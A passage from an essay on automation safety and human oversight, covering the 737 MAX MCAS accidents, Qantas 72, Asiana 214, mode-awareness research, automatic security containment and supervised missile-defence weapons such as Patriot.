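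### Ethiopian 302

On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 took off from Addis Ababa with 157 people aboard. Shortly after lift-off, the left vane's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees while the right one stayed near 15, according to the final report by Ethiopia's EAIB, *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022).

MCAS activated as soon as the flaps were retracted, and moved the stabiliser from 4.6 units to 2.1. The captain trimmed back for only two seconds. MCAS activated again, and this time the captain held the switches for nine seconds, which cut the movement short and returned the stabiliser to 2.3 units. The first officer suggested using the cut-out switches, which disconnect the stabiliser's electric motor, and the captain agreed about 38 seconds after the first activation. When MCAS issued its next command, the stabiliser did not move.

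The pilots had used the cut-out switches to stop MCAS, but the stabiliser was still more than two units too far nose-down. The switches had also disabled the electric trim, so the pilots could move the stabiliser only by turning a wheel in the cockpit by hand. The first officer tried this about 70 seconds later, but it didn't work.

Air pressing on the stabiliser makes the wheel harder to turn, and the pressure grows with the square of the airspeed. The aircraft was flying at about 267 knots when MCAS first activated and had reached its 340-knot limit by the time the first officer tried the wheel, which implies at least 60% more pressure. The pilots were also pulling hard on the column to hold the nose up with the elevator, a hinged surface at the back of the stabiliser. A raised elevator adds a load that makes the wheel harder to turn in the nose-up direction. Relaxing the pull would have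 reduced that load but also let the nose drop when the aircraft was only about 3,000 feet above the airfield.

Reducing power would have helped, but the engines stayed near their take-off setting for most of the flight. The false reading also contributed to this by making the left and right airspeeds disagree, which caused the flight management computer to stop sending valid commands to the automatic throttle. The crew received no explicit alert that this had happened.

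The pilots pulled back on the control column with an average of 94 pounds for two and a half minutes. Then they switched the electric trim back on, presumably because they could not hold the nose up much longer, and briefly pressed the trim switches twice. At the trim rate recorded on the Lion Air flight, they would have needed to hold the switches for about 12 seconds to return the stabiliser to 4.6 units. Five seconds after the second press, MCAS began moving the stabiliser from 2.3 units to 1.0, and the recorders stopped 23 seconds later.

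French and American investigators objected that the Ethiopian report left out the crew's performance. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* reports that some people involved in the investigation thought the crew's performance played a greater role in the accident than the official findings suggest. The high power setting and the short trim inputs support part of this criticism. But they don't excuse the design, because Boeing had justified the design by assuming that crews would respond correctly.

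### Why Boeing expected pilots to cope

According to NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing assumed, in line with FAA guidance, that pilots would readily recognise an unwanted stabiliser movement and immediately trim against it. If the movement continued, Boeing assumed they would follow the runaway-stabiliser checklist, which includes using the cut-out switches.

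On the two accident flights, the captains first used the trim switches 11 and 14 seconds after MCAS started, when it had finished its first movement of the stabiliser. The Ethiopian captain had been pulling hard on the column before that. Pulling back is the most natural way to resist, and it normally trips a switch that stops automatic nose-down trim. MCAS bypassed this switch because it was meant to make the column heavier while a pilot was pulling, so pulling did not stop the stabiliser.

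Boeing had tested pilots' responses in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would. It did not simulate the failed vane that could cause this movement, so the pilots faced none of the other alarms. On the real flights, the false reading that triggered MCAS also set off the stick shaker and the airspeed and altitude alerts. The stick shaker was especially misleading because it warns of a stall, and the correct response to a stall is to lower the nose.

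The stabiliser also behaved unlike a typical runaway, stopping when the pilots trimmed and starting again five seconds later. The FAA has since reworded the runaway checklist to cover movement that is inappropriate for the flight conditions as well as continuous movement.

Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS activation as "major", two grades below "catastrophic", and kept that rating after it gave MCAS more authority. According to Bellamy (2019), the rating meant that Boeing did not have to analyse the failure further. The rating, which relied on an optimistic assumption about pilots, made it easier to approve a system that depended on one vane.

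There was some evidence that crews could handle the failure. On the flight before the Lion Air crash, different pilots flew the same aircraft with the same faulty vane and the stick shaker active. The captain noticed the stabiliser moving and cut off its motor with the cut-out switches. He turned the motor back on, saw the problem return and cut it off again, and the crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight. The FAA concluded from this that an average crew with no prior awareness could deal with the failure, but one success was weak evidence for that, given that the next crew had crashed. After the crash, the FAA ordered operators to tell pilots to use the cut-out switches and leave them off. The Ethiopian crew did use the switches, but before the aircraft was back in trim, and later turned the motor on again.

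### What Boeing changed

The FAA grounded the 737 MAX three days after the second crash. It approved the aircraft's return in November 2020, with new limits on MCAS:

- **Two vanes.** If their readings differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time, MCAS switches off for the rest of the flight and the crew gets a warning light.
- **One activation per event.** MCAS can act again only after the measured angle has fallen well below the threshold. Trimming by the pilots pauses it but no longer resets it.
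- **A limit on the total.** MCAS shuts down before it can move the stabiliser so far that the pilots cannot hold the aircraft level with the column alone.

The new software compares the two angle-of-attack vanes and disables MCAS if they disagree too much. The vanes disagreed by about 20 degrees on the Lion Air flight and by up to 59 degrees on the Ethiopian one, so this check would have disabled MCAS on both. The software also now requires the measured angle to rise from low to high after the flaps retract before MCAS can activate. This requirement alone would probably have prevented the activations, because the left vane was already reading high on both flights when the flaps retracted.

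The FAA also required protection against faults in the flight control computers. Each of the two computers now checks the other's stabiliser commands and can block them once they have differed from its own calculation for a total of one second. All these changes were meant to stop safety from depending on how quickly the crew reacts.

### Qantas 72: three sensors and a gap in the filter

When two sensors disagree, a system cannot tell from their readings alone which one is wrong. An Airbus A330 acted on a false reading even though it had three. On 7 October 2008, Qantas flight 72 was cruising at 37,000 feet off Western Australia when one of its three air data units started sending brief spikes of false values. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset* (2011), the unit was probably labeling the value of one quantity as another, so that an altitude, for example,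 could be sent as an angle of attack. The unit still marked the air data as valid.

The flight control computers compared all three angle-of-attack values. If they agreed, the computers used the average of the first two. If either of those two differed significantly from the others, the computers used a stored value for 1.2 seconds. This dealt with a single spike, but the computers could accept a second one as real. According to a passage quoted in the aviation forum thread *AF447*, this happened only if the first spike lasted less than a second and the second was present 1.2 seconds after the computers detected the first.

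Two minutes after the spikes began, the computers commanded the aircraft to pitch down. According to the same passage, Airbus calculated that the command moved the elevator by 10 degrees, 4 from the stall protection and 6 from a separate function that counters pitching up. The captain pulled back on the sidestick, which at first had no effect. The aircraft pitched to 8.4 degrees nose-down and lost 650 feet. Less than three minutes later it pitched down again, less severely, and lost about 400 feet.

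The first command lasted less than two seconds, hardly enough time for a person to react even if the sidestick had worked at once. It threw almost everyone who was not strapped in against the ceiling. At least 60 passengers had been sitting with their seat belts unfastened. At least 119 of the 315 people aboard, including nine crew members, were injured, 12 of them seriously.

Airbus introduced the gap when it redesigned the filter to fix a problem that flight tests had revealed in the first version, according to the investigators' findings quoted in *A333, en-route, West of Learmonth Australia, 2008*. Neither Airbus's reviews nor its simulations found the gap. This flight was the only known case in which it had pitched an aircraft down in over 28 million flight hours on A330s and the related A340s. ATSB's *Angle or attack processing algorithm* records that Airbus has since redesigned the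 filter again so that false data from any one unit cannot affect it.

### Which safeguards catch which faults

No single check would have dealt with all three false signals. The Ethiopian reading of 74.5 degrees was absurd for an airliner that had just taken off normally, so a range check could have rejected it. The Lion Air vane was wrong by a steady 20 degrees, which is harder to recognise without a second vane for comparison. The computers on the Qantas flight detected the disagreement, but the software handled it badly after the 1.2 seconds were over. A system that compares sensor data also needs a rule for what to do if the data still conflict after its first response.

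The sensors also have to fail independently. If ice freezes two of three vanes in the same position, they will outvote the one that works. (An attacker who plants false data may be able to make all of them agree.)

Limits on how far and how often a protective system can act are useful because they work even when nobody has foreseen the fault. The pitch-downs on the Qantas flight were violent but short, and the ATSB thought this flaw was very unlikely to cause a worse outcome. A single MCAS movement was also survivable, as the Lion Air captain showed repeatedly, but the aircraft became uncontrollable when several added up.

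The condition for repeating an action matters as much as the number of repetitions. When a pilot keeps trimming against an automatic movement, that is evidence that the movement is wrong, yet each correction reset the original MCAS and allowed it to activate again. The new version can activate again only after the measured angle of attack has fallen, so it can still respond to a second real event.

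### The case against switching off

A system that switches itself off when its data conflict cannot help if the danger is real. For MCAS, this is a fairly small loss, because the FAA's tests found that the 737 MAX's stall behaviour meets the rules even without it, although the control column then feels lighter than the rules allow.

When the two vanes disagree, switching the system off is usually the better choice, as some invented rates illustrate. Suppose the vanes disagree on one flight in 100,000, half of the faulty vanes read too high, and a pilot comes close to a stall on one flight in 10,000. If disagreements and near-stalls are unrelated, they will coincide on one flight in a billion. A system that always used the higher reading would act wrongly on about one flight in 200,000, which is 5,000 times as often as the two would coincide.

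False sensor data can both disable a protective system and confuse the people who then need it. In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed probes of Air France flight 447, an A330 over the Atlantic. The autopilot disconnected and the aircraft lost its stall protection. The NTSB notes, in comparing the accident with the 737 MAX crashes, that the failure messages did not help the crew diagnose the problem quickly. The pilots stalled the aircraft, and it fell into the ocean.

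Engineers can reduce this risk without letting the system act on unreliable data. The new MCAS keeps working on one vane if the aircraft detects an electrical fault in the other, because the faulty reading can then be ignored. It switches off only when both readings appear valid but disagree. With a third independent sensor, the protection can continue in that case too, as it has on the A330 since Airbus corrected the filter. The stall warning can also stay on when the system can no longer move the controls, since a false warning does less damage than a dive triggered by false data.

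These options have greater drawbacks when the person cannot take over. Auto GCAS is designed first to do no harm, so it also switches off when its data are unreliable, even though the pilot may be unconscious. A spare sensor is far more useful on such a system than on MCAS, because if the system switches off while the pilot is unconscious, nobody can prevent the crash.

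## Making sure people know what the machine is doing

Switching off a protective system that has bad data is safe only if the people relying on it know that it is off. People also need to know about an automatic action before they can override it.

Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, define mode awareness as a supervisor's ability to track and anticipate what an automated system does. A mode is a setting that changes how a machine behaves or what an input means. On one airliner, for example, pilots used the same display to enter either a vertical speed or a descent angle, and 2,500 feet per minute looked almost the same as 2.5 degrees.

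Early research on mode errors mostly dealt with simple devices such as word processors, which change mode only when the user tells them to. A flight computer can also change mode by itself, for example when the aircraft reaches a set altitude, so a pilot can make a mode error without doing anything.

Sarter and Woods had 20 airline pilots fly a simulated trip. When the pilots had to abort a takeoff, 65% did not realise that the autothrottle, which sets engine power automatically, was controlling the thrust, so they did not disengage it. Only four pilots managed the automation entirely correctly, and one of those four followed the procedure without understanding why it worked. The researchers designed the trip to expose gaps in the pilots' knowledge, so these figures are weak evidence of how often such errors happen on ordinary flights.

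People may not know that a protective system has acted, or why it did. They may also expect protection from a system that is switched off.

### A defence mistaken for an attack

In *Autonomous Defense Induced Disruption* (2026), Enriquez studied how attackers can deliberately trigger a company's automatic containment. CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026) describes an incident Enriquez saw in the spring of 2025, in which the containment was justified but the security team misunderstood it.

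An employee fell for a phishing message and typed a password into a malicious website. Microsoft's Defender software detected this and within minutes disabled the account, forced a password reset and restricted logins on several devices. The company's analysts did not realise that their own software was doing this. They mistook the spreading lockouts for an intruder moving through the network and started an emergency escalation that reached the heads of security. They discovered that the lockouts came from Defender only after further investigation.

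The analysts' mistake is understandable, because an intruder who takes over accounts can also lock people out of several devices within minutes. The software had probably stopped the real attack by then, so the mistake directly caused only an unnecessary emergency. The outcome could have been much worse if the analysts had shut down more of the network in response.

Microsoft says that customers can see all automatic actions and reverse them at any time. But a record of those actions helps only if analysts think to check it, and these analysts were looking for an intruder.

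### Asiana 214: a protection that was not there

On 6 July 2013, a Boeing 777 flown by Asiana Airlines hit a seawall just short of the runway at San Francisco. Three of the 307 people aboard died. The captain flying was experienced but still in training on the 777. An instructor was monitoring, and a third pilot sat behind them. The radio signal that normally guides aircraft down to the runway was out of service, so the crew was approaching by eye, and the aircraft was too high.

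To descend faster, the trainee captain selected a mode called "flight level change", which flies the aircraft to a preset altitude. But the trainee had set that altitude to 3,000 feet less than a minute earlier, in case they had to abandon the landing. The aircraft was at about 1,550 feet, so the autothrottle added power to climb. The trainee disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle.

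Pulling back the levers put the autothrottle into a mode called HOLD, in which it does not move them. The trainee believed that the autothrottle would resume controlling the speed once the pilot let go, and that in any case it would never let the aircraft get too slow. The 777 has an automatic low-speed protection, known as "wakeup", but this protection does not work in HOLD. The times and speeds below come from the NTSB's accident report, as quoted by the aviation writer Albright.

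| Seconds before impact | Event | Airspeed |
|---|---|---|
| 84 | Trainee selects flight level change, and power starts to rise | 172 knots |
| 77 | Levers reach idle, and the autothrottle goes into HOLD | 165 to 169 knots |
| 35 | Aircraft passes 500 feet at the correct approach speed | 137 knots |
| 19 | Runway lights show the aircraft far too low | 122 knots |
| 11 | Low-speed caution sounds | 114 knots |
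| 7 | Instructor pushes the levers forward | About 110 knots |
| 0 | Aircraft hits the seawall | 106 knots |

A climb started 11 seconds before impact would probably still have cleared the seawall, so the crew had 66 seconds after the change to HOLD to correct the problem. A pilot needs much less time than that to push two levers. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the instructor took about 17 seconds to notice the speed was too low, and the trainee took at least 24.

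The trainee had correctly overridden an unwanted climb, but the override also disabled the low-speed protection, and nobody in the cockpit knew. Moore, writing for the pilots' association AOPA, reports that the pilot was "astonished" that the system had let the speed fall so far.

The crew also came close to restoring speed control by accident. The 777 has two flight directors, one for each pilot, which display steering guidance. Turning both off at once, with the autopilot disconnected, would have put the autothrottle back into its speed mode, holding 137 knots. Asiana's pilots had an informal habit of turning both off and then one back on, but this time they turned off only one. Boeing's manuals did not mention that turning both off would change the autothrottle's mode, according to *Operational Factors*, a set of slides from the NTSB's investigation.

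Investigators and the airline disagreed about how much to blame the design. The NTSB named the crew's handling of the approach as the probable cause, including the unintended loss of automatic speed control. It listed the complexity of the automation, and its poor description in Boeing's manuals and Asiana's training, as contributing factors. Asiana said the aircraft gave inadequate warning that speed control had stopped, according to AINonline (2014). The airline has an interest in blaming the aircraft, but several of its instructors also misunderstood the autothrottle, which an unclear design explains more convincingly than one pilot's carelessness does.

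### Announcing the action and giving the reason

The FAA's *AC 25.1329-1C* (2014), its guidance on approving autopilots and autothrottles, recommends that cockpit displays show the current mode and the next one in different places and colours. When the mode changes, the display should flash the new mode or draw a box around it for about ten seconds. The 777's display drew a green box around the word HOLD for ten seconds, and all three pilots missed it. The instructor had been busy with the flaps just before the box appeared.

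The same guidance says that displaying the mode may not be enough, especially when pilots are busy. It recommends an additional alert where missing a mode change would be dangerous, but reserves sounds for special cases. Sarter and Woods favour sound and touch more, because pilots' eyes are often occupied. They cite work by Monk on sound and by Sellen and colleagues on touch, but add that researchers had barely begun to study which signals help.

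The NTSB asked the FAA to develop requirements for a low-energy alert that would take account of speed, altitude and how long the engines need to respond. A sound for every change to HOLD would not have been a good solution, because HOLD is normal in a descent with the engines at idle, and pilots who heard the sound on every descent would soon ignore it. The Asiana aircraft had already been in HOLD at 6,300 feet, where it did no harm. The existing caution was designed for cruising flight, and it sounded only at the last moment when a climb could still work. The engines then needed several seconds to build up power, and about three seconds after the instructor pushed the levers forward, they had reached only about half speed.

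Announcing the action beforehand is even better, but the announcement must not delay the action too long. Security software that waited for analysts to read a notice would give the intruder more time. The software can instead send the notice as it disables the account, which would probably have been early enough to prevent the false emergency in 2025.

People also need to know why the machine acted. If an autothrottle switches itself on to prevent an unsafe speed, the FAA advises that the reason should be "clear and obvious" to the crew. The Asiana aircraft began to climb because of the 3,000-foot altitude setting, which the trainee had apparently forgotten. A message such as "Climbing to 3,000" beside the mode might have led the trainee to correct the setting instead of fighting the levers. Sarter and Woods similarly suggest showing the target next to the mode.

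The FAA based its guidance mainly on experience in service, which is weaker evidence than a controlled comparison of displays. People also need time to read an explanation. In Inagaki's takeoff experiments, clearer displays helped less than transferring authority to the computer. When people have only a second or two, an explanation will mostly help them decide afterwards whether to reverse the action.

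### Marking automatic actions in the log

Sarter and Woods proposed "history" displays that show what people have told the automation to do and what it has done since. A security log can do the same if it marks every automatic action differently from actions by employees or intruders. An entry might read "Account disabled by automatic containment, incident 4172, password entered on phishing site". If the login restrictions on ten devices have the same incident number, an analyst can see that they are part of one automatic response rather than ten signs of an attack.

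The mark should appear wherever analysts first see the lockouts, since a separate log would repeat the problem of 2025. Intruders must also be unable to forge it. Otherwise an attacker could lock out the administrators, and analysts would mistake this for routine containment.

Neither the history display nor the log mark has strong experimental support. The case for marking actions rests on incidents like the one in 2025, but marking an action takes very little effort and does not slow the response.

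### Feeling the machine through the controls

On the 777, the thrust levers move when the autothrottle changes the power, so a pilot with a hand on them can feel what it is doing. Albright thinks the trainee did not have a hand on the levers during the approach, and would otherwise have noticed that they were at idle. This is plausible, but the cue is weaker in HOLD, because a pilot has to notice that the levers are not moving.

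The control column could have given a clearer signal that the aircraft was slowing down. A pilot normally adjusts the trim until the aircraft holds its speed with no force on the column. If the aircraft then slows down, the pilot has to pull to keep the nose up. The trainee had not adjusted the trim after disconnecting the autopilot, and so was already pulling with 15 to 20 pounds of force at the correct speed. William Bramble, an NTSB investigator, pointed out that an increase to 22 or 23 pounds is harder to notice than one from zero to 5 or 10.

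Physical signals, like any others, depend on good data. On the 737 MAX flights where false vane readings triggered MCAS, the stick shaker warned of a stall that was not happening.

### Showing what is switched off

A display can be accurate without showing people what protection they have lost. "HOLD" correctly described what the thrust levers would do, but a pilot had to remember that it also meant no low-speed protection. "TA ONLY", the TCAS message in the Washington collision, has the same fault. A message such as "NO SPEED PROTECTION" would not require the pilot to remember what was missing.

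The position of a switch is an even worse guide. The FAA's guidance does not accept it as the only sign of a mode, because a system can be switched on and still be inactive. The Asiana autothrottle, for example, stayed armed even while it was inactive.

Showing every inhibit all the time would clutter the display, and pilots would stop reading it. A reasonable compromise is to show an inhibit when the danger it affects is possible. Low-speed protection matters much more at 500 feet with the engines at idle than at 30,000 feet.

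### Having fewer modes

Sarter and Woods describe a flight management system that gives pilots at least five ways to change altitude. Each may be convenient in some situation, but pilots have to know how they all interact. In the simulator study, 14 of the 20 pilots believed they could leave the automatic approach mode in at least one way that doesn't work, although they needed to leave it quickly to avoid another aircraft.

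Unexpected links between modes can be fatal. Before a 1990 crash at Bangalore, India, a pilot of an Airbus A320 selected a lower altitude. Normally this would not have changed the mode, but the aircraft was levelling off within 200 feet of its previous target altitude, so it went into a descent with the engines at idle. The crew noticed about 10 seconds before impact, too late for the engines to regain power. FAA guidance now says displays should announce the levelling-off phase, because the same pilot action can have a different effect during it.

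Removing modes is the most direct remedy, since it leaves pilots fewer to confuse. Manufacturers resist it because airlines want different features and some modes save fuel. No group in the simulator study flew with fewer modes, so the study shows that complicated automation confuses pilots but not how much a simpler version would help.

The machine could also reject commands that look like mistakes. On the Asiana flight, it could have required the trainee to confirm a climb during an approach. But pilots climb on purpose when they abandon a landing, and an extra prompt at that moment would be dangerous. Sarter and Woods note that such a system has to infer what the pilot wants, or it will interrupt at the wrong times.

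### Handing back control

Handback is when a machine returns control to a person, either because it has finished acting or because the person has overridden it. Auto GCAS hands back control once the aircraft is clear of the ground. Designers can have the automation stay engaged after an override, disengage with a warning, or return to its earlier mode.

If the automation stays engaged, the protection continues, but the person and the machine may work against each other. On some aircraft, the autopilot disengages when a pilot pushes or pulls with about 25 pounds of force. If a pilot pushes steadily with only 20 pounds and the automatic trim gradually adjusts the tail to oppose the push, the nose will rise sharply when the pilot lets go. In a 1999 Federal Register notice, the FAA listed hazardous interactions of this kind among the known problems with autopilots. Under current guidance, steady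 pressure below the threshold must not create a hazard. An autothrottle that stays engaged can also push the levers forward again after a pilot has pulled them back to abort a takeoff, so the 65% in the simulator study who left it engaged were at risk.

Disengaging the automation makes it clear who is in control, if the person notices. American rules require a light and a distinctive sound when an autopilot disengages, and a caution when an autothrottle does. The person may still be unprepared to take over. For example, when ice builds up on one wing, the autopilot may quietly compensate until it reaches its limit, and if it then disconnects, the aircraft may roll suddenly. In its guidance, the FAA calls the remedy "bark before bite", an alert early enough for the pilots to have their hands on the controls before the autopilot disconnects.

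Returning to the earlier mode would have worked well on the Asiana flight. The autothrottle was controlling the speed until the trainee selected flight level change. If it had resumed doing so when the trainee released the levers, it would have added power as the aircraft slowed to 137 knots. But the earlier mode can be what the pilot wanted to escape. If a pilot pulls up because another aircraft is on the runway, an autopilot that returns to its approach mode will fly back down towards that aircraft.

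HOLD combined disadvantages of the first two options. The autothrottle had stopped controlling the speed, but it was still nominally engaged, so the crew did not get the caution that comes with disengagement. Roger Cox, another NTSB investigator, said in Business Insurance's *US investigators propose review of flight controls after Asiana crash* that if wakeup had worked in HOLD, it would probably have added power about 20 seconds before the impact. That was nine seconds before the last chance to climb away, so it might have prevented the crash.

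This is a good argument for treating routine control and emergency protection separately. A pilot who moves the thrust levers has a reason to take control of the speed, but seldom a reason to give up stall protection. The protection also needs its own override, in case its data are wrong.

Similar problems arise when an analyst releases a computer that security software has isolated. If the software still responds to the old evidence, it may isolate the computer again within seconds, much as the original MCAS kept repeating its action. If the analyst turns off automatic isolation for that computer, the software won't respond to an intruder who is still there. Returning everything to its earlier state can be worse, because it might make a stolen password valid again. The safest option is usually to keep the protection on but require new evidence before it acts again.

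### Practice and trust

Asiana encouraged its pilots to use as much automation as possible, and they usually left the autopilot on until 1,000 feet. The NTSB concluded in *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014) that with more manual flying in training, the trainee would most likely have trimmed the aircraft properly, noticed the falling speed and added power. Albright argues that the pilots lacked practice in visual approaches and did not understand the autothrottle well enough, and disputes the popular view that they simply relied too much on automation. These explanations are compatible, because a pilot who finds the manual task difficult has less attention left for checking the automatic one.

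Bramble said that decades of research show that people monitor automated functions less as their manual workload increases, and that practice and training rarely eliminate the problem. This is a reason to be cautious about the NTSB's conclusion, because more manual flying should make it easier for pilots to take over but may do much less to help them notice that they need to.

Ordinary experience can strengthen a false belief. A pilot may fly hundreds of approaches on which the autothrottle holds the speed and never get slow in HOLD, so each flight seems to confirm that the protection always works. One simulator instructor had taught Asiana's 777 pilots since 2006 but learned of the exception only in 2012, when Boeing updated its manual.

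Telling people about an exception may not be enough either. An Asiana ground instructor had warned the trainee's class about this one. In the simulator study, about 15% of the pilots who had failed to disengage the autothrottle could describe its settings correctly afterwards, but had not used that knowledge when they needed it. However, pilots with more time in highly automated aircraft were better at choosing a suitable mode, while pilots newer to these aircraft tended to use the same mode for everything.

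Bramble also cited a 2012 study in which 60% of pilots did not feel fully comfortable with their aircraft's automation until they had flown it in service for about three months. The pilots estimated that they had learned 42% of what they knew about it on the job. Pilots who feel comfortable with the automation can still misunderstand it. Pilots may also rely on it when they doubt their understanding, as the Asiana trainee did in trusting the system to hold the speed despite admitting to little confidence in how well he or she understood it.

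Training should therefore let people experience the exceptions. In its *Safety Recommendation* (2014), the NTSB asked the FAA to require Boeing to add a demonstration of when the autothrottle does not protect against low speed. A security team could trigger its own containment in a drill, so that analysts learn to recognise the lockouts it causes before they see them in a real attack.

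## Weapons that defend against missiles under human supervision

Ship and base defences have automatic modes because a fast, low-flying missile may come into view only half a minute before it hits. *Hands on the Trigger*, a paper by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), names three American systems that can select and engage targets themselves under defined conditions. All three are decades old. Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that protects ships at close range, Aegis is the combat system of Navy cruisers and destroyers, and Patriot is the Army's ground-based air and missile defence. Crews can usually stop these weapons, but they may have little information to base that decision on except what the system itself shows them.

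### Half a minute from the horizon

The curve of the earth hides a missile that skims the sea until it is fairly close. If a radar is *a* metres above the water and the missile is *b* metres above it, the radar can see the missile at a distance of roughly

*d* = 4.12(√*a* + √*b*) kilometres.

A radar 20 m up first detects a missile flying at a height of 5 m when it is about 28 km away. A missile just below the speed of sound, at 300 m/s, covers that distance in about 92 seconds, and a supersonic one at 900 m/s covers it in about 31 seconds.

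The time available to decide is even shorter. Suppose the ship's interceptor also averages 900 m/s, takes 2 seconds to leave the launcher and must hit the supersonic missile at least 3 km away. A person or a machine must then order the launch within 22 seconds of the missile's appearance. If the radar needs 5 of those seconds to establish a reliable track, 17 remain for the decision. A person who needs the 10.5 seconds that the FAA allows a pilot could just about approve the launch in time.

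The trouble is that one shot may miss. If the crew wants to fire, spend 2 seconds checking the result and still have time to fire again, it must order the first launch about 7 seconds after the missile appears, which leaves 2 seconds for a decision. With interceptors that each have an independent 70% chance of a hit, a second shot raises the chance of stopping the missile from 70% to 91%. Waiting for a person's approval would usually cost the ship that second chance. (The crew can also fire two interceptors together, but then it runs out of them sooner.)

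In a saturation attack, the enemy fires more missiles at once than the defence can handle one at a time. If four arrive together, an operator who must approve each shot has about 4 seconds per missile. A missile at 900 m/s covers the last 1.5 km in under 2 seconds, so a crew that wants to use a close-in gun has to give it permission to fire beforehand.

### What an operator can stop

The details differ between systems, but the sequence is broadly the same.

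| Step | What the machine does | What the operator can do |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Joins radar echoes into a track | Compare the track with other sensors, if there is a link to any |
| Classification | Compares speed, height and heading with stored criteria, and queries the object's identification transponder | Correct the label, for example to "friendly" |
| Engagement order | Ranks the threats and proposes a target, or selects one itself in automatic mode | Withhold approval, or cancel the engagement in automatic mode |
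| Firing | Launches and guides the interceptor | Keep the launchers on standby beforehand, or try to destroy the interceptor in flight |

In semi-automatic mode, therefore, the weapon fires only if the operator consents, while in automatic mode it fires unless the operator vetoes it. American air defence doctrine has two orders for stopping. After "cease fire", the crew stops shooting but lets missiles already in the air continue. After "hold fire", the crew also destroys those missiles if possible, though it cannot recall shells already fired from a gun.

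If an object is misclassified as an enemy missile, the error carries through to the later steps. The operator who has to approve the shot sees an enemy missile symbol on the screen and needs another source of information to tell that it is wrong.

### The rules for supervised weapons

The main American policy on these weapons is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. Under its definition, a weapon is autonomous if it can choose and attack targets by itself after someone has switched it on. A supervised autonomous weapon must also let operators stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable.

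Autonomous weapons generally need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the military fields them. Supervised missile defences are exempt from this requirement. The exemption covers supervised weapons that engage "materiel targets" (equipment rather than people) to defend bases, ships and vehicles with people in them against "time-critical or saturation attacks". A similar exemption covers the supervised defence of deployed uncrewed vehicles.

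The exempt weapons still need realistic testing, a display that trained operators readily understand, and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. If a weapon can't complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended, it must stop or prompt the operator again. But the directive sets no minimum time for the operator to decide. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase with no agreed definition. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) quotes a US government paper's justification for the vagueness, which is that the right level differs between weapons and situations.

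The exemption also depends on what a weapon is intended to shoot at. This is a weak safeguard against mistaken identity, because a crewed aircraft that the computer has mislabelled as a missile looks like a permitted target.

The directive's last known revision dates from January 2023. On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September, and annual reviews after that. The update was still pending in late July, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, so a new version may since have replaced the 2023 text.

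Gallego (2026), a US senator, warned the defense secretary that weaker safeguards would risk friendly fire, and that adversaries might manipulate hastily fielded weapons to cause it. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would require human supervision and a way to intervene (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). The bill would also create a record of failures and near misses. This could be its most useful provision for missile defence, because friendly shootdowns are too rare to reveal how often the software mislabels an aircraft.

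The Congressional Research Service notes that governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 in a UN forum that decides by consensus. By July 2026 they had not agreed on a treaty, partly because they disagree about how to define these weapons, according to Just Security.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. Fox News reported that a Patriot also mistakenly tracked an American fighter, which bombed a radar in response. Over the same period, Patriots appear to have shot down nine Iraqi ballistic missiles.

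The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to base on 23 March. According to the British board of inquiry, Patriot's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Patriot crew saw the symbol for such a missile coming straight at them and had about a minute to decide. They queried the aircraft's identification transponder, got no answer and fired.

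Much of what went wrong was outside the crew's control. The computer's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they covered models from all over the world. The Tornado's transponder had probably failed. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could not check the track against the wider air picture. Their training had concentrated on generic threats and included little about the weapons Iraq had or how to recognise false alarms. The board thought that if the crew had held fire, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft when its flight path changed.

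A minute is almost six times the FAA's 10.5 seconds, so the crew had time to refuse the shot. But everything they could see supported firing, and waiting would have been very dangerous if the missile had been real.

The second aircraft was a US Navy F/A-18, shot down on 2 April. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, describes the incident in *Army of None* (2018). After the Tornado's loss, crews kept their launchers on standby so that the computer could not fire without a further human step. A battery then detected what appeared to be a ballistic missile but was a false track. The officer in charge ordered the launchers made ready to prepare for firing, but the system was in automatic mode and launched two missiles as soon as the launchers were ready. The missiles shot down the F/A-18, which was in the area, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

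If Scharre's account is right, the standby setting worked as an override, and the crew took the system out of standby without meaning to authorise a shot. This was a failure of mode awareness as well as classification. CNAS (2017), a Washington think tank, attributes the two shootdowns to a complex mix of human and machine failures.

### What the investigators concluded about trust

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the defense secretary, called Patriot a substantial success in the war but found three main weaknesses. The equipment for identifying friendly aircraft performed poorly. Patriot and other battlefield sensors could not combine their data. The system ran largely automatically, and operators were trained to trust its software. SpaceNews summarised the last point as too much autonomy and reported that the panel wanted troops to have a larger role in choosing targets.

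The identification problem had already appeared in exercises. According to Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*, the panel called it "not exactly a surprise" and was puzzled that there had never been enough support for a robust fix.

The panel thought a largely automatic way of operating would be needed against heavy missile attacks, but the attack in 2003 was light. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, over 4,500 for each of the nine missiles. Two wrongful shootdowns in 41,000 flights is one in about 20,000, which sounds like excellent performance. Yet two of the eleven targets that Patriot shot down were friendly. This is the base-rate problem that Axelsson described in intrusion detection, with aircrew in place of log entries. (The error rate is only a rough measure, because some flights never came near a Patriot and others passed several.)

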